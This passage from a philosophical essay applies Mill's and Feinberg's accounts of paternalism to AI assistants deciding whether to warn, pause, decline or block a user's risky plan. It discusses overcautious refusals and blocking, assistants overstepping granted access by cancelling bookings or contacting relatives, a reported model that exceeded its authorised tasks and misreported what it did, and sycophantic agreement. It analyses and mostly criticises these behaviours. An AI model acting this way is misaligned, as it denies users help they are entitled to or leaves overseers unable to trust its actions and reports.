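The tribunal may not treat the choice itself as proof of illness. Feinberg imagines Mr Roe, who asks his doctor for a drug, hears that it will harm him, and replies that harming himself is what he wants. The answer is odd enough to justify a closer look. But it would be circular to infer from the choice that he is ill and then dismiss the choice because he is ill. The state must leave him alone if there is no independent sign of illness, severe depression or great agitation, and no family whose interests need protection.

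Feinberg finds several circular arguments of this kind in the play *Whose Life Is It Anyway?*. Mr Harrison, a sculptor almost totally paralysed by an injury, wants to leave hospital, though he will die without its care. His doctor argues that so intelligent a man would never calmly choose to die, so Harrison must be unbalanced. A psychiatrist tells him that his obvious intelligence weakens his case, because it gives him resources for living that other patients lack. Harrison calls this a Catch-22, since a good argument for letting him die counts as a reason not to. The hospital would no doubt also refuse him if he argued badly.

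Harrison is deeply depressed, as most people would be in his place. Feinberg thinks depression can distort judgment but doesn't always, and that the way to find out is to talk to the person. The questioner should check whether the person understands his situation, reasons coherently, keeps to the point and is consistent. Harrison passes easily. One psychiatrist finds his choice rational but says he thinks it is the wrong one. Feinberg sees no conflict in this, because the decision is Harrison's to make. The judge in the play orders the hospital to free him.

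### People who do not believe the warning

Releasing someone is simple when he says he knows about the danger and accepts it, but much less so when he hears the warning and thinks it is false. Feinberg imagines a pedestrian who reads the sign at the bridge and tells the policeman that it is a lie, perhaps a capitalist plot. According to Feinberg, Arneson, who opposed all paternalism at the time, saw no ground for stopping the man even temporarily if the bridge was plainly marked as unsafe, because the mistake was then his own. Feinberg would keep holding him, because the man has chosen to cross a safe bridge and the real one is unsafe. Feinberg also thinks an agonising death would be an excessive punishment for stubbornness.

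But the policeman already knows what he set out to learn, so this is no longer a temporary intervention. He is now preventing a nonvoluntary act, and he may have to keep doing so for as long as the man remains unconvinced.

Feinberg limits this power to cases where others are nearly certain of the danger. He would stop an inventor who plans to jump from a tall building with cloth-wrapped iron wings strapped to his arms, but not Dr Brink, a scientist who has spent ten years developing plastic wings. Brink has defended them against his colleagues, most of whom think his data don't support his claims. Nobody knows for sure whether the plastic wings will work, so Brink has a right to make his own scientific mistake.

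Police in Singapore may order banks to restrict a person's accounts if officers reasonably believe that the person is about to send money to a scammer, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). Rajah & Tann Asia's *Protection from Scams Act in Force from 1 July 2025*, a law firm's summary, adds that the police may do this only as a last resort, after trying other ways of convincing the person.

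The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that a restriction order lasts 30 days, that the police can renew it up to five times, and that the person can still withdraw money for daily living. An order can therefore last up to 180 days. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025* explains that the order stays in force during an appeal and that the Commissioner of Police makes the final decision. In support of the law, the minister Sun Xueling cited a 64-year-old woman who gave a supposed lover S$400,000, and said that transfers made by the victims themselves accounted for 94 per cent of losses over nine months.

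The order is easier to defend than holding a lone man at a bridge, because the scammer is wronging his victim. But the police issue it after informing the person and failing to persuade her, so it resembles holding the pedestrian who suspects a plot. Six months is a long time to restrict her on a reasonable belief, which is weaker than the near certainty Feinberg asks for. His principle would also require the police to lift the order if she accepted that the man was probably a fraud and still wanted to send him the money.

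### Whether bystanders may check or must

Mill permits others to seize the man at the bridge but does not require it. Feinberg makes it a duty to check on the man with the arsenic and the drunk at the deep stream, but in the case of the policeman and Doe he says only that force is justified.

He doesn't explain the difference, but a duty to rescue would account for most of it. Most people think that a passer-by who could save a drowning stranger with little risk or effort ought to do so, and a man about to poison himself by mistake needs rescuing just as much. On this view, the duty lapses if stepping in is dangerous, for instance when Doe is swinging the axe. It is also mainly a duty to find out whether the man means to do it. A bystander who has asked and learned that the man means to take arsenic has done what Feinberg requires, and Feinberg then forbids him to use force.

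### When a check is worth its cost

A bystander deals with one person, but a harbour authority might want a rule about stopping everyone who sets out along Carla's path. A simple calculation, which is not Feinberg's and uses invented quantities, illustrates the choice. Suppose a share *q* of the people stopped did not know about the danger, each of them would lose *L*, by their own valuation, if nobody stopped them, and the check burdens everyone by *c*. Stopping *N* people prevents losses of *NqL* and imposes a total burden of *Nc*, so the check is worthwhile when *qL* is greater than *c*. The authority has to use people's own valuations of their losses, because otherwise it would be imposing its values on them.

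Suppose 1,000 people set out and 100 of them don't know about the tide, so *q* is 10 per cent. A few minutes' delay counts as a harm of 1 for each person, the same as wet boots on the scale used for Carla. The values of *L* come from the same example and take into account how likely each harm is.

| | Low stakes (wet boots) | High stakes (drowning) |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not know | 100 | 100 |
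| What each of them would lose | 0.5 | 500 |
| Total loss avoided | 50 | 50,000 |
| Total cost of stopping 1,000 people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Result | The check costs 950 more than it saves | The check saves 49,000 more than it costs |

At high stakes, the check would be worthwhile even if only 3 people in 1,000 were ignorant. This fits Feinberg's view of suicide, that the gravity of the harm can justify an inquiry without any presumption. At low stakes, the check would not be worthwhile even if all 1,000 were ignorant, which fits what he says about the jam.

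In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) defended a similar idea, asymmetric paternalism, which favours rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to everyone else. Waiting periods are one way of trying to do this. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) lists laws in various places that make people wait before they buy a gun, have an abortion, marry, divorce or adopt, as well as cooling-off periods in which buyers can cancel a large purchase. A fixed wait has a definite end, and no official has to judge anyone's state of mind. But someone who made up her mind years ago waits as long as someone who decided this morning, and the wait gives neither of them any new information.

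The calculation leaves out people who ignore the check. For example, the risk of being stranded overnight and falling ill scored 20. If the check works for all 100 people who don't know about that risk, it prevents 2,000 points of harm and imposes a burden of 1,000. If half of them ignore it, it prevents only 1,000 points of harm, which equals the burden.

It also leaves out the insult to the 900 who knew. *Paternalism at a Distance* describes an argument by the political philosopher Jonathan Quong that treating an adult as unable, even temporarily, to pursue his own good rationally diminishes his moral status. If each of the 900 minded the insult slightly more than wet boots, stopping people to prevent some from being stranded would no longer be worthwhile. Stopping them to prevent drowning would still be worthwhile, unless each of the 900 minded the insult more than fifty times as much.

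How far Quong's argument applies depends on what the check implies about the person. Telling someone about a tide he couldn't have known about doesn't suggest that he reasons badly, but asking whether he is in his right mind does. So a check on what people know is easier to justify than a check on their sanity, even when both take the same time.

A deeper objection is that the sum adds one person's losses to another's delay. Feinberg denies that a gain in safety can make up for even a small violation of sovereignty, yet his principle lets the fisherman stop people whose choices are fully voluntary. His best answer is probably that the fisherman can't yet tell these people from those whose choices aren't voluntary, and must release them as soon as he can. A hard antipaternalist would reply that 900 people still had to stop for the sake of 100 strangers. The objection is much weaker if a clear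 sign at the start of the path can serve the same purpose.

### Asking again

Once Carla says she knows about the tide, the 10 per cent figure no longer applies to her. Ten's rule on The Victorian Web is not to interfere again with someone who has objected, and this seems right as long as nothing has changed. If a storm has come up since she answered, or she has been drinking, the fisherman has a new reason for suspicion and may ask again. A note of her answer, like the entry in Mill's poison register, would save her the same conversation with the next fisherman.

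A second check would also find fewer uninformed people. Suppose the first check reaches 95 of the 100 people who didn't know, and they wait for the tide to go out. Of the 905 who go on, only 5 are still ignorant. A second check against being stranded would bring a gain of 100 and a loss of 905. Against drowning, the gain would be 2,500, which still exceeds the loss, but only if the check reached the five people who missed or ignored the first warning. The informed would also have more reason to feel insulted.

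Repeated checks can also wear people down. If fifty of the informed walkers go home because they are sick of answering questions, a careless authority might count fifty accidents prevented, when in fact fifty people have lost a trip they wanted. So the number of people who turn back is a poor measure of whether a check works. A better test is whether any answer would persuade the questioner to let the person go ahead. If none would, and he brings no new information, he is applying pressure rather than finding out whether the choice is theirs. Harrison's doctor does this when he treats every argument for the decision as another sign of illness.

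Pressure need not involve force or falsehood. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argued that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of her judgment, conveys that distrust and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide. Bondy (2024) replied that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic: it interferes with a person's inquiries for the sake of her own knowledge or understanding. He also defended such interference against a challenge to its justifiability. Tsai's conditions seem to fit the fifth repetition of a warning much better than the first, because by then she learns only that the speaker doesn't trust her answer.

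If she gives in, her agreement proves little. Ten has a related worry that someone who interferes with children or people with mental illness may shape their values until they approve of the interference. He calls the result manufactured consent. A competent adult questioned ten times may also say whatever will end the questions.

The hardest cases are those in which the person keeps changing his mind. Feinberg discusses a farmer of 59, paralysed after a cow kicked him in the neck, who had spent months going in and out of intensive care. When he was clear-headed, he and his family said that he did not want a ventilator again. Three weeks later he had pneumonia and, agitated and confused from lack of oxygen, asked for one. His sons wanted the doctors to follow the earlier refusal. Feinberg would have given him the ventilator, because the doctors could act differently next time if that proved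 wrong, but they could not undo his death. By the same reasoning, Feinberg would probably want the woman's assistant to arrange a lift home the first time she begged for one, whatever she had told it on day one.

Feinberg then supposes that the cycle repeats. Each time the farmer recovers, he is more disappointed that the doctors saved him, and he asks them, calmly and before witnesses, to ignore his next panicked request. A 1976 California law let patients revoke such refusals whatever their mental state, so it would have kept him in the cycle indefinitely. Feinberg thinks this is too cautious. He declines to set a number of repetitions, but says that by the second, fifth or eighth time there is less and less justification for overruling the farmer's settled wish.

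## How an AI assistant's position differs from the passer-by's

The assistant has only a few lines of text from the woman who wants to fast and whatever it can find in the accounts she has opened to it, whereas the doctors could see that the paralysed farmer was confused and the fisherman can see Carla's face. The assistant also differs from a passer-by because the woman asked for its help, a great many other people use the same system, and any power it has over her plans is power she lent it. Some of these differences give an assistant more room to go beyond a warning, but most give it less.

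### Time to warn

Mill lets anyone seize the man at the bridge because there is no time to warn him. An AI assistant usually has time to warn. When the woman asks it to book a cabin, it can warn her before making the booking. The fast becomes dangerous over days and weeks, so even after the booking she can read a warning, sleep on it and cancel the next day. On Mill's wording, that removes the ground for stopping her by force.

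Having time also makes Feinberg's temporary intervention less harmful. The fisherman has to run after Carla and hold her before he can ask about the tide, while an assistant only has to send a question and wait. The earlier calculation counted a few minutes' delay as a harm of 1. Suppose a one-line question does a tenth of that harm. Checking people against a risk that scores 20, such as a night stranded on the island, is then worthwhile if more than 5 in 1,000 of them don't know about it, rather than more than 50. The insult of being questioned doesn't shrink in the same way, so the harm falls by less when the question is about someone's sanity.

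On long tasks, an assistant may again lack time to warn the user. Suppose a user gives her assistant thirty errands and goes to bed. While ordering a herbal remedy, the assistant finds that the remedy reacts dangerously with a medicine she takes. She won't read a warning until morning, so she is as hard to reach as Carla would be if she were out of earshot. Holding the order overnight probably does her little harm. But if the errand is to buy shares at a price that lasts a minute, holding it amounts to refusing it. Unlike a passer-by, though, the assistant could have asked her before she went to bed what to do if it found a danger.

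Users also act without the assistant's help. If the woman writes from the cabin on day twelve that she feels faint and is about to swim across the lake, she doesn't need the assistant to do it. The assistant can warn her while she keeps reading. This is the moment most like the bridge, and also when the assistant differs most from Mill's officer, who can physically stop the man.

### What an assistant has ascertained

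Mill's bridge "had been ascertained to be unsafe" before anyone seized the man. An AI assistant may have equally good grounds for a general claim, such as that a month-long water fast without medical supervision can kill, but it usually has much less information about the particular case. It can't tell from a user's request how much she weighs, whether her heart is sound, or whether a friend who is a nurse will visit every morning.

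In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg discusses disagreements about fact in one of three dialogues between Dr Doe and his patient Mr Roe. Roe asks for a drug, Doe refuses to prescribe it because it will injure him, and Roe replies that it won't. Feinberg says that a layman who contradicts a physician on a medical fact is presumably wrong, so he treats Roe like the pedestrian who disbelieved the sign at the bridge and lets the state back the doctor. The principle Arneson held at the time implied that Doe need only warn Roe.

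As with Dr Brink's wings, the answer changes if nobody knows whether the drug is harmful. Suppose Roe is a distinguished biochemist whose own experiments suggest the drug is beneficial, while the official view is only a cautious government laboratory's best opinion. Feinberg would then have a special board exempt him from the ban.

An assistant's position differs from Dr Doe's. It may know more general medicine than most passers-by, but it hasn't examined anyone, and its mistakes have a known pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for replies that could distort a user's picture of reality, and found severe cases, such as confirming a delusion or inventing information, in 0.076 per cent of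 conversations. The most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what the user already believed, followed by false precision, meaning exact claims about things nobody can know.

An assistant that agrees too readily would tell the woman that she is in no danger, and one given to false precision might tell her that she will collapse on day nineteen. Neither assistant would know whether it was right. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that a system that always appears certain becomes an authority, while one that shows its uncertainty leaves moral responsibility with people. Their paper is conceptual and tests no users, but its advice fits Mill's view that when harm is uncertain, we may warn someone but not stop them. An honest warning includes how uncertain the harm is. The woman also has time to check what the assistant tells her, unlike the man on the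 bridge.

Sometimes an assistant knows more than any stranger could. If it can read the woman's e-mail, it may find a letter from a cardiologist telling her never to miss a meal. That would bring the case much closer to one of ascertained danger and justify a more specific warning. But she gave the assistant access to her mail so that it could make bookings, and she may not want it to search her medical history for reasons to doubt her.

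### Judging capacity from text

Mill's ban on force does not cover children or people who are delirious or too excited to reflect. A passer-by can usually recognize a child and can often smell alcohol. An assistant has to judge from spelling, vocabulary and whatever the user chooses to mention, and a tired surgeon may type much the same sentence as a bright fourteen-year-old.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, think that for minors the problem goes beyond disguise. They worry most that an assistant that speaks as if it cared about the user could shape a child's idea of relationships before the child can question it. This may happen without any sign in the dialogue, in which case the only available clue is that the user is a minor. They concede that methods of checking age are imperfect and that users learn which disclosures trigger restrictions.

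They reject protecting adults by group, because no list of vulnerable groups is complete and a person may become vulnerable within months, after a divorce or a lost job. Calling someone fragile also encourages others to override her own account of what she needs. They propose that a system respond to the situation evident in the conversation, such as acute distress or a request to confirm a suspicion, and drop the assessment when the situation ends. This fits Mill's exception, which depends on a person's present state. It would also keep an assistant from treating the woman as unstable a month after she wept.

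An assistant can still misjudge a user from the conversation. Sharma and colleagues estimated that about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which they define as severely compromised capacity, for instance in an acute crisis. Suppose an assistant recognises 95 per cent of such users. Out of a million conversations, about 3,333 involve one, and it flags about 3,167 of them. The share of its flags that are correct then depends on how often it wrongly flags other users. The error rates in this table are invented.

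| Share of other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Chance that a flagged user is really in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,167 | 49,833 | 6% |
| 1% | 3,167 | 9,967 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 3,167 | 997 | 76% |

Even a fairly good detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, because the condition is rare. Real detectors may do worse than the middle row. Sharma and colleagues' main classifier came within one step of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four steps, so this counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The classifier also read whole conversations, whereas an assistant has to judge part-way through. The figure of one in 300 comes from the same classifier, so it may include false alarms.

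The harm done by a wrong flag depends on what the assistant does next. Nearly 50,000 wrongly flagged people might shrug off a kind question, but the same number of messages to sisters and employers would do a great deal of damage. In every million people, the assistant in the table also misses 167 who are in a severe state. A warning given to everyone who asks about a long fast reaches them too, without anyone having to diagnose them.

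In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) tested what assistants do when a user is upset but not in obvious danger. In each of three scripted conversations, the user said first that the day had been so hard it felt like dying, and then that people treated a thirty-year-old as past it. Depending on the script, the last message asked which luxury item would impress people, where to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, with a mention of appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Lee ran each script 100 times on each of three commercial models, 900 sessions in all, and coded the last reply on two separate questions.

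| Model | Replies that told the user the request wouldn't solve the underlying problem | Replies that still supported it as a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

All three models nearly always gave something like a warning, but they differed in what they did next. When asked about the luxury item, Claude gave no shopping advice and asked the user roughly four questions per reply, sometimes seven. GPT and Grok recommended things to buy. According to Lee, restriction sacrifices the user's autonomy and trust, while facilitation reinforces the belief that a handbag will cure the distress.

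Feinberg's rules separate the three scripts more sharply than Lee's coding does. Distress makes a choice less voluntary, but buying an expensive bag does little lasting harm, so even a distressed person's choice to buy one is voluntary enough. On his view, withholding advice about handbags is therefore hard to defend. Appetite suppressants can injure people, so an assistant has a better reason to ask a distressed person questions first.

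Lee's experiment involved no real users, and its 100 sessions mostly repeat one conversation because Lee set the models to vary their replies as little as possible. The coding also assumes that the wish for the bag is a symptom of distress. The earlier messages are good evidence that the user is distressed but much weaker evidence that the distress causes the wish, since many people who aren't distressed want designer bags. Lee proposes only that an assistant include one remark offering another way of seeing the problem, without contesting what the user wants, and Mill would have little reason to object to that.

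### Helping as well as watching

A passer-by who does nothing leaves the man to his own choice, whereas an assistant that does nothing has refused a request, and one that helps has contributed to whatever follows. Mill asks whether people may counsel or instigate what another person is free to do. He admits that advice is not strictly self-regarding, because it affects someone else, but he argues that the reasons for leaving people free to act at their own peril also support leaving them free to consult one another. By that argument, an assistant that explains long fasts or drafts a fasting schedule does nothing that society may punish, though the argument doesn't oblige anyone to help.

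Mill hesitates over advisers who profit from what they encourage, such as the keeper of a gambling house. One argument is that earning a living from an otherwise permitted activity can't make it criminal, and that people should be as free to persuade as to dissuade. The opposing argument is that the state may at least treat it as an open question whether gambling is bad. It may then keep away persuaders who can't be impartial, so that people choose for themselves. Mill finds "considerable force" in the second argument, but won't say whether it justifies punishing the keeper while the gambler goes free. He is firmer about sellers of strong drink. Their interest in promoting excessive drinking is a real evil that entitles the state to restrict them and demand guarantees, though not to ban a trade that people need for its legitimate uses.

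A company that earns more the longer people use its assistant resembles the drink seller. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve users' well-being, criticises developers for now optimising for proxies such as engagement and retention. Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence that what pleases users can fail to serve them. Among conversations that Claude users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and the researchers acknowledge that the result could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

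Unlike a drink seller, the developer doesn't sell the thing that harms the woman, which is fasting. Its income depends little on whether she eats, but may depend a great deal on whether she finds the assistant agreeable. So Mill's suspicion of sellers applies best to an assistant that praises her plan to keep her talking. It supports laws that require guarantees from developers, such as clear warnings, but it doesn't justify the assistant in stopping her. Fear of lawsuits pushes a company the other way, towards refusing, but neither motive is concern for her good.

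Mill also assumed that a person who receives advice remains the judge of it. Sharma and colleagues found some users who called the assistant "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did, though severe cases of this were much rarer than severe vulnerability. To such a user, "I wouldn't do this" comes close to an order, and an assistant that keeps arguing the point may end up making the decision. An assistant can therefore need to show more restraint than a friend when persuading someone, even if it says only true things.

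The passer-by never told the man that the bridge was safe, but an assistant may have helped to cause the user's mistake. The same researchers found signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations that a user had actually adopted a distorted view of reality, including people who acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had confirmed. If the assistant praised month-long fasts last week, correcting that is more urgent than warning a stranger would be, just as someone who gave a traveller wrong directions owes him more than an onlooker does.

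### What the doctor may ask that the passer-by need not

Feinberg observes that if a person can end his life without help, a criminal law against it is pointless. When he needs weapons, drugs or someone to administer them, it matters a great deal whether others may help, and the key question is whether his request is voluntary. A stranger may often walk past without asking, but a helper can't reasonably do so when the stakes are high, for the same reason it was wrong to go ahead with the drunken deal before B was sober. So an assistant, as a helper, has more reason to ask questions than a passer-by does, and this is the clearest way its position widens the limit.

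In one of the remaining dialogues, already described, Mr Roe says that he wants to be harmed. In the other, he accepts that the drug will very probably harm him but says the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg calls this second case the "litmus test" that separates liberals from paternalists. Roe has no false beliefs, and he may hold a considered view that a short, intensely pleasant life is best. If nobody else's interests are directly at stake, the state can't overrule him without claiming a power to declare people's philosophies sick.

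| What the woman might reply to a warning | Matching reply from Mr Roe | What the assistant would still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "A month on water is perfectly safe." | "You are wrong about the harm." | Whether she has evidence, and whether the danger to her in particular is established |
| "I hope it does hurt me." | "Harm is what I want." | Whether anything apart from the wish suggests illness or crisis |
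| "I know it could kill me, and the month alone is worth it." | "The pleasure is worth the harm." | Whether she has really grasped the danger and is free of pressure |

Doe can examine Roe, phone a colleague and see him again on Thursday. An assistant would have to settle the last column from text, and its answers would be less reliable at every point. It therefore has reason to ask carefully and not to be too confident in what it learns.

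The dialogues also differ from the woman's request in a way that favours the assistant. The law makes doctors the gatekeepers of prescription drugs, so Doe's refusal carries the force of the state. Feinberg's verdict on the hedonist limits what the state may forbid, but it does not require Doe to sign the prescription. The woman can book her own cabin in five minutes, so her assistant's refusal takes less from her and also protects her less.

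### One disposition for everyone

The fisherman decides only about Carla, whereas developers who train an assistant to treat solitary fasting in a certain way decide about everyone who asks. In that respect a trained disposition resembles a law, which Pope said has to treat everyone alike. But unlike a law, an assistant can ask each person a question and respond to the answer. If a hundred fishermen judge differently, Carla will probably meet a sensible one sooner or later. If the assistant wrongly treats everyone who wants to fast alone as ill, it will make the same mistake with each of them, and again with the woman when she comes back tomorrow.

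Small delays also add up. If an assistant asked a question that takes five seconds to answer in every one of 100 million conversations a day, people would spend about sixteen years of combined time on it daily. This is a good reason to ask only about plans that are really dangerous. But an assistant that never spoke up could do much more harm than a passer-by who never says anything to strangers. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at their measured rates, 100 million daily conversations would include about 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

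Mill remarked that a higher price amounts to a ban for anyone who can't pay it. Getting an assistant's help may also take time, patience or fluent writing, so an overcautious rule can likewise shut out people who lack them. A woman with a doctor in the family can get round a refusal with one phone call. A man who can't afford a doctor, and who asked a free assistant how to fast more safely, may fast anyway and know less, so the rule would fall hardest on the people it was meant to protect.

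Dependence makes this worse. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines a self-driving car, built to keep people from harm, that refuses to go anywhere in bad weather. If people no longer drive themselves, the car's refusal is a ban on travel. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) raises a similar worry about search engines, which can put harmful pages almost beyond reach by ranking them low or filtering them out. It also presents the opposing argument that overriding someone may be justified to prevent great and irreversible harm, and notes that critics will object to even small intrusions. Unlike a friend who won't discuss a page, a search engine that hides it may leave the searcher unaware that it exists.

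Xu and colleagues add that refusing people on a supervised service doesn't give them a human being to talk to. They expect these people to move to openly available models or role-play communities, so a rule that looks safe could expose more of them to harm and make the harm harder to see. This prediction could be wrong for many users, some of whom would just give up. It seems plausible for a thirty-day fast, because instructions are easy to find.

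*SIGMA* (2026), a paper about training models on a written specification, defends the opposite default, that a model should make unconsidered risks clear and then respect the user's choice. It argues this partly on the grounds that assuming people can't handle help is "usually mistaken". The table of wrong flags supports that claim about users' sanity, because few are in a severe crisis, but not about their knowledge. Many people planning a long fast might not know the danger, and a rule of always helping after a warning relies on their having read and believed it.

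### Acting outside instructions

Mill allows "any one else" to seize the man, and a passer-by who does so uses his own strength, whereas an assistant acts through the user's password, bank card and address book. The woman lent it these so that it could arrange her month away. If it uses the card to cancel a cabin she booked herself, or the address book to write to her sister, it is turning the access she gave it against her, for a purpose she never agreed to. A human secretary who did this out of kindness would still have broken her employer's trust, though she might have a good excuse if a life depended on it.

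People also need to be able to predict what their assistant will do. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks or accurately tell users what it had done. Nothing in the report suggests that the model meant to protect anyone. But a developer who sees an assistant cancel a booking without instructions can't easily tell whether it acted out of concern for the user or from a general habit of overstepping, and training that rewards such concern may encourage overstepping. This difference restricts what an assistant may do more than any of the others. It counts most heavily against blocking and telling other people, and hardly at all against an open refusal, which uses none of the user's powers.

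Some roles may carry their own authority. The law requires a fiduciary, such as a trustee, to act in another person's interest. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) considers an AI system that looks after the data from a person's brain implant and refuses to share them with a recipient it rates as untrustworthy, although the person has weighed the risks and decided to go ahead. The paper calls this paternalism and proposes that the system share the data once the user demonstrates genuine understanding. This is close to Feinberg's temporary intervention. An important difference is that the user must prove their understanding to the system, whereas Feinberg did not want to make John Doe prove himself.

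Laukkonen and colleagues want the authority to come from the user. They distinguish consented guidance, where people authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their deeper goals, from imposition, where somebody else sets the goals. Some people may want an assistant that simply follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their resolutions. They also ask when a system may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to say what flourishing is, but they leave both questions open. The paper's contributors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose training decisions will determine how their assistants act in such cases even if these questions remain unresolved.

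Consent makes an intervention much easier to defend, but the person may change her mind. *Position* would let users choose how much pushback they get and override or reduce it later, and grants that choosing it at the start doesn't remove all paternalism. Suppose the woman asks her assistant on day one to stop her from extending the fast past day ten, and on day ten tells it to forget that. A safeguard she can switch off gives her a reminder and perhaps a pause, while one she can't switch off lets her earlier instruction overrule her present one. The same conflict arose over her lift home, but here the later choice is the more dangerous one, and ten days without food may have left her less able to make it.

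## What would justify an assistant in pausing, declining, blocking or telling someone else

An assistant that won't let the woman switch off her own safeguard on day ten is blocking her, and blocking needs much more justification than asking her a question. Explaining and warning need almost no justification, because they take only a little of her attention. The other responses take more from her. The table applies Mill's and Feinberg's rules to each response.

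| Response | What it takes from the user | Mill's rule | Feinberg's rule | What a hard paternalist might add | When it must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Time and patience | Allowed, as persuasion | Allowed, if everything the assistant says is true | Frightening her with more than the truth | When she has understood and answered |
| Pause and ask | A delay | Allowed, so that a warning reaches her in time | Allowed when there is a serious doubt about a dangerous choice | A waiting period for everyone | When her answer settles the doubt |
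| Decline | Help, and the trouble of finding it elsewhere | Not force, so not forbidden | Right if her choice is not voluntary enough, otherwise up to the helper | Refusing because the plan is bad for her | When the doubt has gone |
| Block or undo | The power to carry out her own choice | The danger is established and certain and there is no time to warn her, or she cannot reflect | Her choice is not voluntary enough, or there is no time to find out | A grave enough danger, even if she understands it | When she understands or recovers, and still wants to go on |
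| Tell someone else | Privacy, and control over what others do next | As for blocking, since the person told may use force | As for blocking | Telling her family even when she is clear-headed | After the one message that was necessary |

### Pressing and exaggerating

Mill expected people to press good advice on one another, so the assistant may raise the danger of a long fast again after the woman has dismissed it. Repeating the warning too often may make her less willing to listen. Lee, who tested how assistants answer distressed users, draws on motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor avoids confronting a reluctant client. Lee also cites research on reactance, people's tendency to resist a message that seems to threaten their freedom. The experiment did not measure whether pressing users makes them more stubborn, so that possibility is a reason for caution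 but not a finding about assistants.

Exaggerating a danger is not persuasion of the kind Mill had in mind. In Arneson's example, a man overstates the dangers of smoking to his friend Sally, and so replaces the weight she gives to the things at stake with his own. To use invented numbers, suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 30 to Sally, a serious illness would cost her 100, and her chance of getting one is 20 per cent. Her expected loss is 20, which is less than 30, so by her own values she should smoke. Her friend thinks the pleasure is worth only 10. If he tells her that the chance of illness is 50 per cent, her expected loss appears to be 50 and she gives up the idea. He disagrees with her about the value of the pleasure but misleads her about the risk, so she never finds out that they disagree.

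The lie makes Sally's choice less voluntary, and Mill lists fraud with force among the means of success in competition that society may forbid. A hard paternalist could still defend the lie if it probably saved Sally's life and deprived her of only a few cigarettes.

That defence is weaker for an assistant, because it talks to so many people. Suppose that out of every 1,000 users, it truthfully warns 10 that their plans could kill them and gives the same warning to 40 others whose plans are merely unwise. Only one in five of these warnings is true, and a user who learns this has good reason to ignore its warning about a month without food. An assistant can also mislead with true statements, for example by describing every death from fasting but leaving out that medical supervision lowers the risk.

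### Pausing to ask

A serious doubt about whether the user knows of a grave danger or is in a fit state to decide is enough to justify pausing. Something in her request or records may raise that doubt, or the harm may be so great that even a small chance of a mistake matters.

The assistant's question should be about the doubt that led it to pause. A user can answer "Did you know that this ticket isn't refundable?" in one word, but she would have to justify herself to answer "Why do you want to go there alone?" The assistant should also tell her what it will do if she doesn't answer, because an indefinite pause amounts to an unacknowledged refusal.

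Mill's rule allows a shorter pause than Feinberg's. When the harm is uncertain and the user is able to reflect, Mill would let the assistant pause only until she has read the warning. Feinberg would let it pause until her answers show whether her choice is voluntary enough, which might take several questions if her life is at stake. A hard paternalist might make her wait a week even after her answers showed that the choice was voluntary enough, hoping she would change her mind.

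### Declining

A refusal leaves the user free to act, but how free depends on what else she can do. The woman planning her fast could easily book the cabin herself, but a blind woman who does everything online by speaking to her assistant may have to wait from Sunday until her carer comes on Thursday. If the cabin is gone by then, the assistant has in effect blocked her and needs the justification for blocking. The same is true if the assistant agrees to a plan, lets the user rely on it, and refuses halfway through, when she is at the station without a ticket.

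An assistant should also be open about refusing. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a training method called safe completions, in which the model stays as helpful as it can within safety limits, perhaps by giving a partial or general answer instead of unsafe detail. That can be better than a flat refusal, as long as the user knows the answer is partial. If she thinks she has the full instructions for a fast, the missing part could put her in more danger than a refusal would.

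It is harder to say whether an assistant may decline to help with a choice that it accepts as voluntary. Soft paternalists have no reason to want it to decline, but they don't think anyone has to help. If the assistant declines because the plan is bad for the user, it is acting on a hard paternalist's reason, though in the mildest available way. A developer may have other reasons for declining, as Feinberg's unwilling surgeon does. For example, it may not want its product to contribute to a death.

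OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for not leaving this decision to the model. The company wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of its published rules and the instructions of developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. It says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and it lists preventing serious harm to users among its goals. On this approach, a refusal that protects a user from herself should come from a rule she can read, not from the model's opinion of her life.

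The assistant may also think a choice is *probably* voluntary but not be sure enough, given the stakes. It can't examine the woman planning her fast, so it may reasonably decline to manage thirty days without food while admitting that she may know what she is doing. That doubt doesn't justify refusing all help connected with the plan. Refusing to tell her which symptoms mean she must stop, or to book her train home, makes the fast more dangerous and begins to look like punishment.

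### Blocking, undoing and telling

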